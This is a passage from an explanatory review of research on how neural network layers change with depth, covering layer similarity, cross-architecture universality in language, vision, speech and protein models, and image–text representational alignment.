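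The grown models also show that layers can be similar and still be needed. Their middle blocks had similar weights, and swapping two blocks of four layers did fairly little damage. Reversing the order of four consecutive layers did much more, especially across the boundary between two blocks. Each position in a block seems to have its own role. For example, the third layer of each middle block draws on the output of almost all earlier layers. Copying probably encourages the same roles to recur across blocks, because each new block starts with the roles of the block it came from.

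### Dropping layers at random

Stochastic depth is a training technique that skips each layer at random with probability p. If p is 0.2, all 12 layers of ViT-Base run in about 7% of forward passes (0.8¹²). Because the previous layer may be skipped, a layer has to process inputs from several depths. This should be easier if the representations at those depths are similar.

Jacobs and colleagues tested the effect by training ViT-Base from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with values of p from 0 to 0.9. They excluded the models with p of 0.7 or more from most of the analysis because they trained abnormally. In the other models, a higher p made the layers more similar to each other and made it easier to train a copy that reuses a few blocks. Both the original models and their copies also classified images more accurately when p was higher.

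The researchers deliberately varied p, so this is causal evidence that stochastic depth makes layers more similar and easier to copy in small-scale training. It doesn't show that the similarity makes copying easier, since p could affect the two separately. Jacobs and colleagues say that isolating the mechanism will require controlled training at larger scale.

In the same study, removing the residual connections from an untrained vision transformer made copying only slightly less accurate, so the shared sum in the residual stream can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also reduced weight decay so that a model would overfit its training images. Copies of its checkpoints remained accurate until overfitting began, then became worse at reproducing the CLS vector. So training can also make the layers harder to replace with a few repeated blocks.

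### Sparsity and averaging

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers and otherwise kept the architecture the same. It then replaced each layer in turn with the linear function that best imitated it, and counted the layer as useful if the loss rose by more than 10%. The paper's table lists 12 useful layers in the 12-layer model and 18 in the 32-layer model. Its text gives lower shares, 75% and 53%, but in both cases the share of useful layers falls with depth. Perplexity improved only from 13.72 to 13.47, although the 32-layer model had about two and a half times as many parameters as the 12-layer model.

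Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes use about the same share of their depth. Those models also differ in width, which might compensate for the extra layers, and the two studies define a useful layer differently.

Muhtar and colleagues also examined sparsity, by which they mean anything that reduces how many weights or connections take part in a computation. They varied weight decay and text length, let attention heads share keys and values, and compared ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feedforward networks for each token. Sparser models generally had lower variance and more useful layers. A combination of these measures raised the average accuracy of a 32-layer model by 4.6 points.

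Changing these settings probably caused the improvements, but the idea that they worked through variance is still an interpretation, because weight decay and longer texts also affect many other things in training. The accompanying proof assumes that the weights are independent of which connections are inactive, which the researchers acknowledge is not true when sparsity develops during training. LayerNorm Scaling changes the variance more directly, but it did not increase the use of late layers in experiments by Kapl and colleagues.

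Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that the part of a language model's loss that depends on depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers. They offer another after-the-fact explanation, that similar layers probably average out each other's errors. If each layer made an independent estimate with the same expected squared error, the average of 20 estimates would have half the expected squared error of the average of 10. But dividing a smooth process into twice as many steps can also halve the error. Liu and colleagues consider this explanation less likely, although it would fit Csordás and colleagues' finding that a deeper Qwen model spreads similar computation over more layers.

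## Do different architectures follow the same course?

Training settings affect how much a model's layers resemble each other and how much the late ones contribute, so independently trained models could easily differ in what happens at each depth. Researchers call a pattern universal if it recurs in such models anyway. For depth, universality could mean three things, and each needs its own test:

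- **The same order of concepts.** Every model might represent colours before objects. Researchers can test this with probes or neuron labels in each model, and only the order counts.
- **The same curve over relative depth.** A quantity such as estimated dimension might rise and fall at the same relative depths. The test is to measure it at every layer and compare the curves.
- **The same arrangement of inputs at matching depths.** Two texts that are close together a third of the way through one model might also be close a third of the way through another. Here researchers have to run the same inputs through both models and compare each layer of one with each layer of the other.

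Two models can follow the same course in one sense and differ in another. Both might represent parts of speech before sentiment, but one could finish doing so at 20% of its depth and the other at 60%. Their dimension curves could also be identical even if one model groups texts by topic and the other by length.

### Nearest neighbours in language models

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, tested the arrangement of inputs in 24 models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII. The models have 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. The researchers ran 2,048 web texts, mostly news articles, through each model and recorded the last token's vector after every layer. For each text, they then found the ten others with the most similar vectors. The agreement between layers A and B is the average share of neighbours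 they have in common:

agreement(A, B) = average of |N(A, x) ∩ N(B, x)| / 10

where N(A, x) is the set of text x's ten nearest neighbours in layer A. Two layers that picked neighbours at random would score about 0.005.

For a text about ice climbing, layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 40 of Gemma 2 9B share six of the text's ten neighbours. Layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma share seven. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama share none, so for this text, each is more similar to a Gemma layer than to the other Llama layer.

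Wolfram and Schein compared whole models using a grid with a row for each layer of one model and a column for each layer of the other. Agreement between layers was highest along the diagonal, where their relative depths are similar, and it was about as high there for middle layers as for early and late ones. In all 276 pairs of models, average agreement was higher near the diagonal than away from it. Neighbouring cells aren't independent, because neighbouring layers are alike, so the researchers also compared each grid with scrambled versions made from its own five-by-five blocks. The difference remained statistically significant for every pair.

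This test is lenient when the models differ a lot in depth. For an 80-layer and a 32-layer model, it counts 49 of the larger model's layers as "near the diagonal" for each layer of the smaller one. Each layer's single best match in the other model is better evidence that layers match by relative depth. According to the paper, that best match is never far from the same relative depth.

But the paper also reports that the first 15 to 20 layers usually match one to one, regardless of model size, and that the middle layers of Llama 3.1 70B correspond to far fewer layers in Mistral 7B. Layer 15 is at 47% of Mistral's depth but only 19% of Llama's, so relative depth is a poor guide to matching early layers when models differ greatly in depth. This fits Lombardo and colleagues' finding that the early phase takes up a smaller share of deeper models. The linear maps that matched best at equal relative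 depth were between two Qwen models that were closer in depth, with 28 and 48 layers.

### Surface features and shared data

Different models might share neighbours because their vectors reflect the same superficial cue. Many of the neighbours that Llama's layer 10 and Gemma's layer 20 share for the ice-climbing text end with a request to follow someone on Twitter, and the last token's vector could easily reflect how a text ends. Wolfram and Schein found no such cue for layers 30 and 40, though they may have missed one. Even if a shared cue explained why two layers agree, it would not explain why the neighbours change with depth in similar ways in both models.

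They also tested 2,048 strings of random characters. Early and late layers often agreed between models because both placed strings with the same last few characters close together. But the early layers of one model also agreed with the late layers of another, so the diagonal disappeared. The middle layers of different models disagreed. Surface features can therefore produce high agreement without the diagonal.

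In another test, one model received passages from English books and the other received German translations of them. Agreement was lower, but a weak diagonal remained, and the middle layers agreed most. Some of what the models share must therefore survive translation. This could be meaning, although names, numbers and passage length also survive translation.

Shared training data is harder to rule out. The models probably learned from overlapping collections of web text, and the study did not train any models on separate data. It compared Gemma 2 9B with a version further trained to follow instructions. The two versions agreed at every depth on web text, but their late layers agreed much less on prompts that contain instructions. Training can therefore change how the late layers arrange the kind of text it targets, so similar training data plausibly contributes to the agreement between models.

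### Models without attention

Two of the 24 models depart from the standard transformer, and both show the diagonal pattern. One of them, Mixtral, is the only mixture-of-experts model in the study, and it keeps the attention modules and residual stream of an ordinary transformer, so its result is weak evidence about whether a very different design would behave the same way.

Falcon Mamba is a better test because it is a state-space model with no attention. Such a model compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size state, which it updates at every token. Falcon Mamba still has a residual stream, so researchers can compare its layers with a transformer's.

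*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared the 48-layer state-space model Mamba-1.4B with the 24-layer transformer Pythia-1.4B, using the nearest neighbours of 10,000 individual tokens rather than of whole texts. The two models' neighbours agreed closely at matching depths, and Pythia reached this agreement after about 4% of its training.

In the transformers, a single direction accounted for a large share of the variance across about 500,000 token vectors, while the variance was spread more evenly across directions in the state-space models. In Jamba2, a hybrid of attention and Mamba (state-space) layers, the main direction's share rose after each attention layer and fell over the Mamba layers that followed. Because this pattern repeats within one model, it is good evidence that attention causes the difference.

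The dominant direction doesn't seem to hold more of the information about facts in one architecture than in the other. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained probes to identify facts such as a person's occupation, then removed the strongest directions from the vectors. The probes' accuracy fell by similar amounts in the transformers and the state-space models.

*Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) compares how measurements change with depth in six transformers, nine state-space or similar recurrent models, and six hybrids. It uses effective rank to measure the diversity of the tokens within a text. Effective rank resembles e^H, the effective number of directions from matrix-based entropy, but uses the square roots of the eigenvalues, so one very long vector has less influence. With 100 vectors of length 1 and one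 of length 100, all at right angles, the long vector makes up 50% of the total instead of 99%.

On average, the transformers kept 87% of their peak diversity after the last layer, the recurrent models 55% and the hybrids 56%, but individual models varied widely around these averages. In the table, a peak of 1 would mean that the tokens are spread equally across all available directions.

| Model | Type | Peak diversity | Share kept at the output |
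|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | transformer | 0.47 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | transformer | 0.57 | 63% |
| Mamba-1.4B | state-space | 0.56 | 35% |
| Gated-DeltaNet-1.3B | recurrent | 0.43 | 92% |
| Mamba2Attn-2.7B | hybrid | 0.54 | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | hybrid | 0.49 | 83% |
| Falcon-H1-1.5B | hybrid | 0.50 | 15% |

Pythia, Mamba and Mamba2Attn were trained on the same text collection, the Pile, so different training data can't explain the gap between them. Architecture alone doesn't cause the gap either. When Hoang and colleagues replaced many of the trained weights with random ones, the order reversed, and the recurrent models and hybrids had on average three to nine times the transformers' diversity at the output. The loss of diversity in Mamba's late layers must therefore develop during training.

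Tokens have similar neighbours at matching depths in Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B, but the two models' diversity curves end very differently. Both results can hold because stretching a few directions can change the effective rank a lot while leaving most of the nearest neighbours in place. Both models were trained on the Pile, so this comparison doesn't test whether they would still agree if trained on different data.

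There is little evidence on whether concepts appear in the same order in state-space models as in transformers. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) calls it an open question whether a fixed-size state changes the concepts a model learns. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) reports that transformers depend most on what their early layers learned in pretraining, while their late layers are the easiest to adapt to a new task. In Mamba, these two groups of layers partly overlap. The paper suggests this is because every Mamba layer reads the current token directly. But a transformer's late layers can also read the original embedding from the residual stream, so this can't be the whole explanation.

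Ordinary transformers also differ by family, for example in how many layers they can do without, the depth at which the estimated dimension of their representations peaks, how similar distant layers are, and which depth is best for classifying texts. But even when the dimension peaks at different depths in two models, inputs that are neighbours in one model's peak layers tend to be neighbours in the other's.

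### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

In 2021, Raghu and colleagues used CKA to compare vision transformers with ResNets, which are convolutional networks. Nearly all layers within a vision transformer were similar to each other, even early and late ones. A ResNet's layers fell into a lower and an upper stage, with much less similarity between the two stages.

In a direct comparison, the lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the first quarter of a vision transformer, and the upper half resembled roughly the next third. The transformer's last layers were less similar to any part of the ResNet, probably because they mainly work on the CLS token. So layers at the same relative depth in the two architectures don't correspond.

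One reason is that a vision transformer can combine information from the whole image as early as its first layer. Raghu and colleagues compared the outputs of different groups of attention heads in that layer with the ResNet's lower layers. The heads that attend to nearby patches were the most similar, and similarity fell steadily as the heads attended further away.

The uniformity of vision transformers may be compatible with later findings of distinct phases, such as those of Jacobs and colleagues in DINOv2. CKA compares the whole residual stream, so it can stay high even when later layers add something new. Suppose an early layer has one neuron, with activations (−3, 0, 3) for three images, and a later layer keeps it and adds a second neuron with activations (−1, 2, −1). A linear classifier can separate the second image from the other two only in the later layer, yet the CKA between the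 two layers is 0.95.

The 2021 study also found a change halfway through the network. For each module, Raghu and colleagues divided the length of the vector carried by the residual connection by the length of the vector the module adds to it. In the first half of the network, this ratio was high for the CLS token and lower for the patches, so the modules mostly changed the patches. In the second half, the ratio was reversed, so they mostly changed the CLS token. Vision transformers can therefore have distinct phases even if CKA between layers is high throughout.

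The order in which concepts appear through the layers is more widely shared than these CKA patterns, since the neuron labels also progress from colours to objects in ResNet-50.

### Shared dimensions in 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for the properties that vision models have in common. They compared 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers and 12 models of other designs, using 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they calculated how similar every pair of photographs is, then approximated these similarities with 50 "dimensions". A dimension here is a list with one score per photograph, none of them negative:

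similarity(i, j) ≈ w₁(i)·w₁(j) + w₂(i)·w₂(j) + … + w₅₀(i)·w₅₀(j)

Two photographs are similar if they both score highly on the same dimensions, such as one for animals or one for round shapes. The researchers paired each dimension with one in every other model and calculated the squared cosine similarity between the two dimensions' scores. A dimension's universality is the average of these similarities over all other models, corrected for chance. A universality of 1 would mean that every model has exactly the same dimension.

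Architecture had no statistically significant effect on universality among 64 models trained on the same ImageNet task. Only nine of the models were neither convolutional networks nor transformers, and the confidence interval for the share of variation explained by architecture extends to 29%, so a moderate effect is still possible.

The study also tested the effect of training data more directly than the language-model comparisons do. Seven CLIP models with the same architecture but different web-scale datasets had unusually similar universality scores. In a separate group of four models, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. The exact dataset therefore seems to matter little if it is broad, but a narrow dataset makes a model less like the others.

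These results come from the penultimate layer. Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at three earlier depths and asked raters whether the photographs with the highest scores on each dimension shared a concept, a visual property, both or neither. The second row of the table gives the rank correlation between a dimension's universality and the share of raters who saw a concept, with or without a visual property.

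| | 10% depth | 50% depth | 90% depth | Penultimate layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean universality | 0.377 | 0.349 | 0.243 | 0.196 |
| Correlation with semantic content | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Towards the output, dimensions recur less across models on average, but those that do recur are increasingly tied to concepts. The two rows are compatible because one is an average over all dimensions and the other compares dimensions within a single depth. Suppose eight out of ten early dimensions recur in most models, and nearly all ten concern colour or texture. Mean universality is then high, but its link with concepts is weak because few of the dimensions represent concepts. If only three out of ten late dimensions recur, and these represent animals, food and vehicles, the mean is lower and the link is stronger. The ratings fit this account, since raters labelled only 3% of the early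 dimensions as purely semantic, compared with 19% in the penultimate layer.

Mahner and colleagues caution that the means come from different reference sets, since early dimensions are scored on their agreement with other models' early layers and late dimensions on their agreement with late layers. In a control, the penultimate layers of untrained networks had a mean universality of 0.223 when compared with each other, higher than the trained models' 0.196. They scored only 0.047 when compared with the trained models, close to the 0.030 for random noise. Networks can therefore agree without having learned anything, because they process the same images in similar ways. Some of the high agreement in early layers may have this cause, but the control covered only the penultimate layer.

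Comparing models at equal relative depth may also lower some of the scores. If the middle of a ResNet corresponds to the first quarter of a vision transformer, as the CKA comparison suggests, pairing their middle layers would understate how similar the two models are.

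## Do the patterns hold across text, images, speech and proteins?

In text, image, speech and protein models, the early layers mostly represent details of the input, and properties that depend on more of the input become easier to read in later layers. The last layers vary more across models. In some models they are the best layers for identifying an image's class, while in others they return to representing details of the input or shift to predicting the next token. Skean and colleagues attribute this variation to the training objective rather than the kind of data. Their image experiments partly support this, but speech and protein models don't fit a simple division between autoregressive models and the rest.

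### Image models with different objectives

Of the five image models Skean and colleagues tested, only AIM, which is autoregressive, had a dip in entropy and its best accuracy in the middle layers. In the other four, accuracy and invariance both rose with depth, so deeper layers gave altered copies of the same input more similar vectors. The researchers suggest that predicting one patch after another forces a model to compress distant details early and expand the relevant features again later.

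All five models process images, so the kind of data can't explain why AIM differs. But AIM is a single model, and its developers trained it on different images from the others. Autoregressive models also normally restrict attention to earlier positions, so the objective and the attention pattern change together. Skean and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had retrained with attention in both directions. The version trained without labels had higher entropy than the original Llama 3, but the version that also had supervised training had lower entropy. So the direction of attention doesn't determine the entropy by itself.

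iGPT, the other autoregressive image model with a known profile, fits the claim, because its photographs of the same class are most often neighbours about 40% of the way up. Text models fit less well. Mamba is autoregressive, yet its entropy changes less with depth than Pythia's. BERT is masked and has no valley, but its intermediate layers still give better text embeddings than its last. A model can therefore have useful middle layers without an entropy valley. Since a single very long vector can also produce a valley, AIM's accuracy curve is better evidence for the claim than its entropy.

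### Speech models

wav2vec 2.0, a speech model from 2020, turns every 20 milliseconds of sound into a vector and passes these vectors through a transformer. Its training hides stretches of the sequence, and the model has to pick the correct content for each gap from several alternatives. The objective is thus both masked and contrastive.

Pasad and colleagues' *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) measured mutual information in wav2vec 2.0, which is how much a layer's vectors reduce uncertainty about the speech sound or word at that point. In the 12-layer version, information about speech sounds was highest around layers 6 and 7. In the 24-layer version, it peaked at layer 11 and again around layer 18, with a drop in between, while information about word identity stayed about the same from layer 12 to layer 18.

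The review *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022) reports that the layers of wav2vec 2.0 generally represent acoustic detail first, then classes of speech sounds, then word meaning, before returning towards sound. The last layers of the protein model ESM-2 also return towards the input. Both models learn to fill in hidden parts of their input, which favours restoring detail in the last layers.

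The review also reports that after wav2vec 2.0 was fine-tuned to transcribe speech as letters, its last layers, especially the final two, no longer went back to representing the audio itself. They represented spelling, speech sounds and words instead. The architecture and the kind of data stayed the same, so this is cleaner evidence for the effect of the training objective than a comparison of separately trained image models.

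Pasad and colleagues extended the work to 11 models in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022). They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of a layer's activations that correlate most strongly with weighted sums of another set of values, such as word labels. Information about speech sounds and words was concentrated in different layers depending on the model, and the pattern followed the training objective even though the training data differed. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (2023) again found that the objective affects which layers represent words best. The curves across layers kept their shape when the researchers tested speech from another domain. These studies only compare speech models, so they can show that the objective matters, but they can't rule out that the kind of data, such as speech or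 text, matters too.

Speech models differ from text models most clearly in the early layers. A text token already identifies a word or a large part of one, and a probe can usually predict a word's part of speech from its embedding alone. A speech model has to assemble each word from a dozen or more vectors, and in wav2vec 2.0 words are easiest to identify from the middle layers onwards. The same relative depth can therefore correspond to different stages of processing in speech and text models.

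In more recent brain recordings of people listening to speech, reviewed by López-Cardona and colleagues, predictions of brain activity improved steadily through the layers of Whisper's encoder. Whisper learned from transcripts, so this fits the change in wav2vec 2.0 after it learned to transcribe. However, brain activity during listening also reflects the sound itself, so a good prediction doesn't show that Whisper's last encoder layer represents meaning.

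### Objective and kind of data

The table combines these results with those for the other models. The brackets show where in the model the most abstract property tested was easiest to read, or where the representation was most useful.

| | Autoregressive | Masked | Contrastive or self-distilled | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Pythia, Llama 3 (middle) | BERT (before the last layer) | – | – |
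| Images | AIM, iGPT (middle) | MAE, BEiT (last) | DINOv2 (last), Perception Encoder (depends on the task) | ViT (last) |
| Speech | – | wav2vec 2.0 (middle), also contrastive | – | Whisper's encoder (last) |
| Proteins | – | ESM-2 (middle) | – | – |

The autoregressive column supports Skean and colleagues, since its text and image models agree. The masked column, the only one with all four kinds of data, does not, because its image models differ from the text, speech and protein models. If the objective alone determined the profile, MAE should resemble BERT and ESM-2.

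Part of the explanation may be that "masked" covers different training methods. MAE learns with an extra decoder that restores the missing patches, and researchers discard this decoder before studying the model. The "last" layer of MAE was therefore an intermediate layer during training. BEiT has no such decoder, so this can't be the whole explanation. The models are also tested on different kinds of tasks, such as recognising an ImageNet class, a speech sound or a distant relative of a protein.

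Seven of the 16 cells are empty. ESM-2 is the only protein model, so its return to the input could come from masking or from something about proteins. An autoregressive protein model would help separate the two. Text has no entry for contrastive training because embedding models such as NV-Embed-v2 usually start from a language model trained with another objective. The training objective clearly affects the last layers, but the kind of data could affect them too.

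### Images and their captions

Depth profiles can look alike even if two models organise their inputs differently. A more direct test is to give photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, and check whether both models place the same items close together. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that vision and language models become more alike in this respect as they get larger. They propose that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

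Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. As in Wolfram and Schein's comparison of language models, they counted shared neighbours, matching each image's ten nearest images in the vision model against its caption's ten nearest captions in the language model. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average. They repeated this for every pair of layers and reported the highest score.

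*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores for all pairs of layers. DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B aligned mainly in their later layers. Their highest score was 0.143, between layer 21 of 24 in DINOv3 and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, which means that these layers shared about 14% of their neighbours. The last layers never gave the highest score. Two vision models reached 0.538 in their later layers, and two language models reached about 0.5 at many pairs of early and middle layers.

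The researchers also reduced each layer's vectors to their main directions of variation. About 100 directions preserved most of the agreement, although the language models' vectors have 1,536 to 5,120 numbers. Using far fewer directions destroyed the agreement.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found a similar rise in agreement with depth by predicting one model's vectors from the other's. But even early language layers predicted late vision layers, while early vision layers predicted no language layer well. A likely reason is that a caption already contains the word "dog", whereas a vision model has to infer the dog from pixels. Some of the agreement may therefore not depend on the language model's later layers.

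*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds models of three-dimensional shapes and again finds the best matches in intermediate to late layers.

Sharing neighbours is a weaker condition than having interchangeable vectors. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) tested encoders with about a billion parameters on tasks that require matching images with text, such as retrieval. CLIP did well in its deepest layers. DINO and MAE stayed near the baseline at every depth, although both had good representations within each kind of data by 60% to 70% of the way through their layers. This suggests CLIP's training on captions matters a great deal for direct transfer between images and text.

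### What the agreement measures

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that searching for the best pair of layers gives deeper models an advantage. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by luck. Wider vectors also inflate CKA, as small samples do.

To correct for both effects, the study shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then repeats the whole search many times. If T is the original best score and τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled searches exceed, the calibrated score is

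T′ = (T − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if T is below τ. For example, a best score of 0.14 with a τ of 0.02 becomes 0.12.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive to small distances showed no agreement between the models after calibration. The models thus seem to agree on which items are close together, but not on how close they are.

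Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question even this agreement about neighbours in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Among only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another vehicle. Among millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, and the language model a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they no longer match. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models for the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger collections.

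The score stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. The original test also used about 1%, so it measured agreement on broad categories. Text paired with video or audio followed the same pattern, in collections of up to 100,000 items.

Missing detail in the captions could cause some of the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues therefore had a language model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement improved as the captions got longer, but only up to 100 to 250 words. By one measure, the correlation between all pairwise distances, it reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models. They conclude that vision and language models organise fine detail differently. But even a long caption can omit the details that distinguish two photographs of the same breed of dog, so missing information could still explain some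 of the remaining disagreement.

The two 2026 studies also seem to disagree about whether better language models are more like vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the earlier trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst and colleagues found a moderate correlation with the Wikipedia captions (0.46) and a stronger one with detailed, human-written captions (0.66). It was still 0.59 after they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. The correlation was stronger for a science test than for MMLU, and was not significant for school mathematics. They used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, though, so their trend also concerns broad categories.

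*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that such measures can't determine what a representation is about. If the test images contain dogs but no foxes, a model that represents "dog" and one that represents "dog or fox" can arrange the images identically. A larger and more varied set of images would reveal this difference, but others could remain.

The evidence therefore supports a partly shared organisation of broad categories across images, text and video, but it is weaker for audio. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, better language models did not match an audio model more closely, perhaps because the audio captions were very short. None of these comparisons includes computer code, and all of them are between separately trained models, so they differ from cases where several languages may share concepts within one language model.

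### Visual concepts in multimodal language models

A multimodal language model such as Gemma 3 passes an image through a vision encoder, then processes the result together with text in the layers of a language model. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) studied these layers in six models from the Gemma, Qwen and LLaVA families.

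For each concept, the researchers took 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without. At each layer, they calculated the average difference between the paired images' vectors at the last token. They then added this difference to the residual stream while the model described another image, and recorded the layer where this brought the description closest in meaning to the concept.

In Gemma 3, emotions such as disgust peaked in the middle layers, and abstract concepts such as justice mostly peaked in the late ones. The best layers for visual styles varied widely. Some objects peaked at layer 19 and others at layer 33, apparently in the 4-billion-parameter model, which has 34 layers. The two groups did not differ clearly in the meaning of their names or in their concept vectors. For objects that peaked at layer 19, the effect weakened in deeper layers, while for the others it stayed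 strong up to the end. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model discards some objects after recognising them and keeps refining others.

The late peak for abstract concepts resembles the general move from concrete to abstract, but the experiment doesn't show where a concept first appears. Near the output, the added vector may only make the concept's name more likely as the next word. The second image in each pair for objects was the same photograph with the object edited out, but for peace it was a different photograph that represented war, so the two images could differ in many other ways. Abstract concepts were also much harder to induce. At the best layer of the 4-billion-parameter model, the method succeeded in 30% of cases, compared with 90% for emotions.

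The 4- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models had similar patterns, while the other families differed considerably. Deng and colleagues conclude that training strategy and model configuration determine where visual concepts have their strongest effect. All six models process images and text, so the kind of data can't explain the differences between families. But the families differ in their vision encoders, architectures and training data, so the comparison can't show which of these is responsible.
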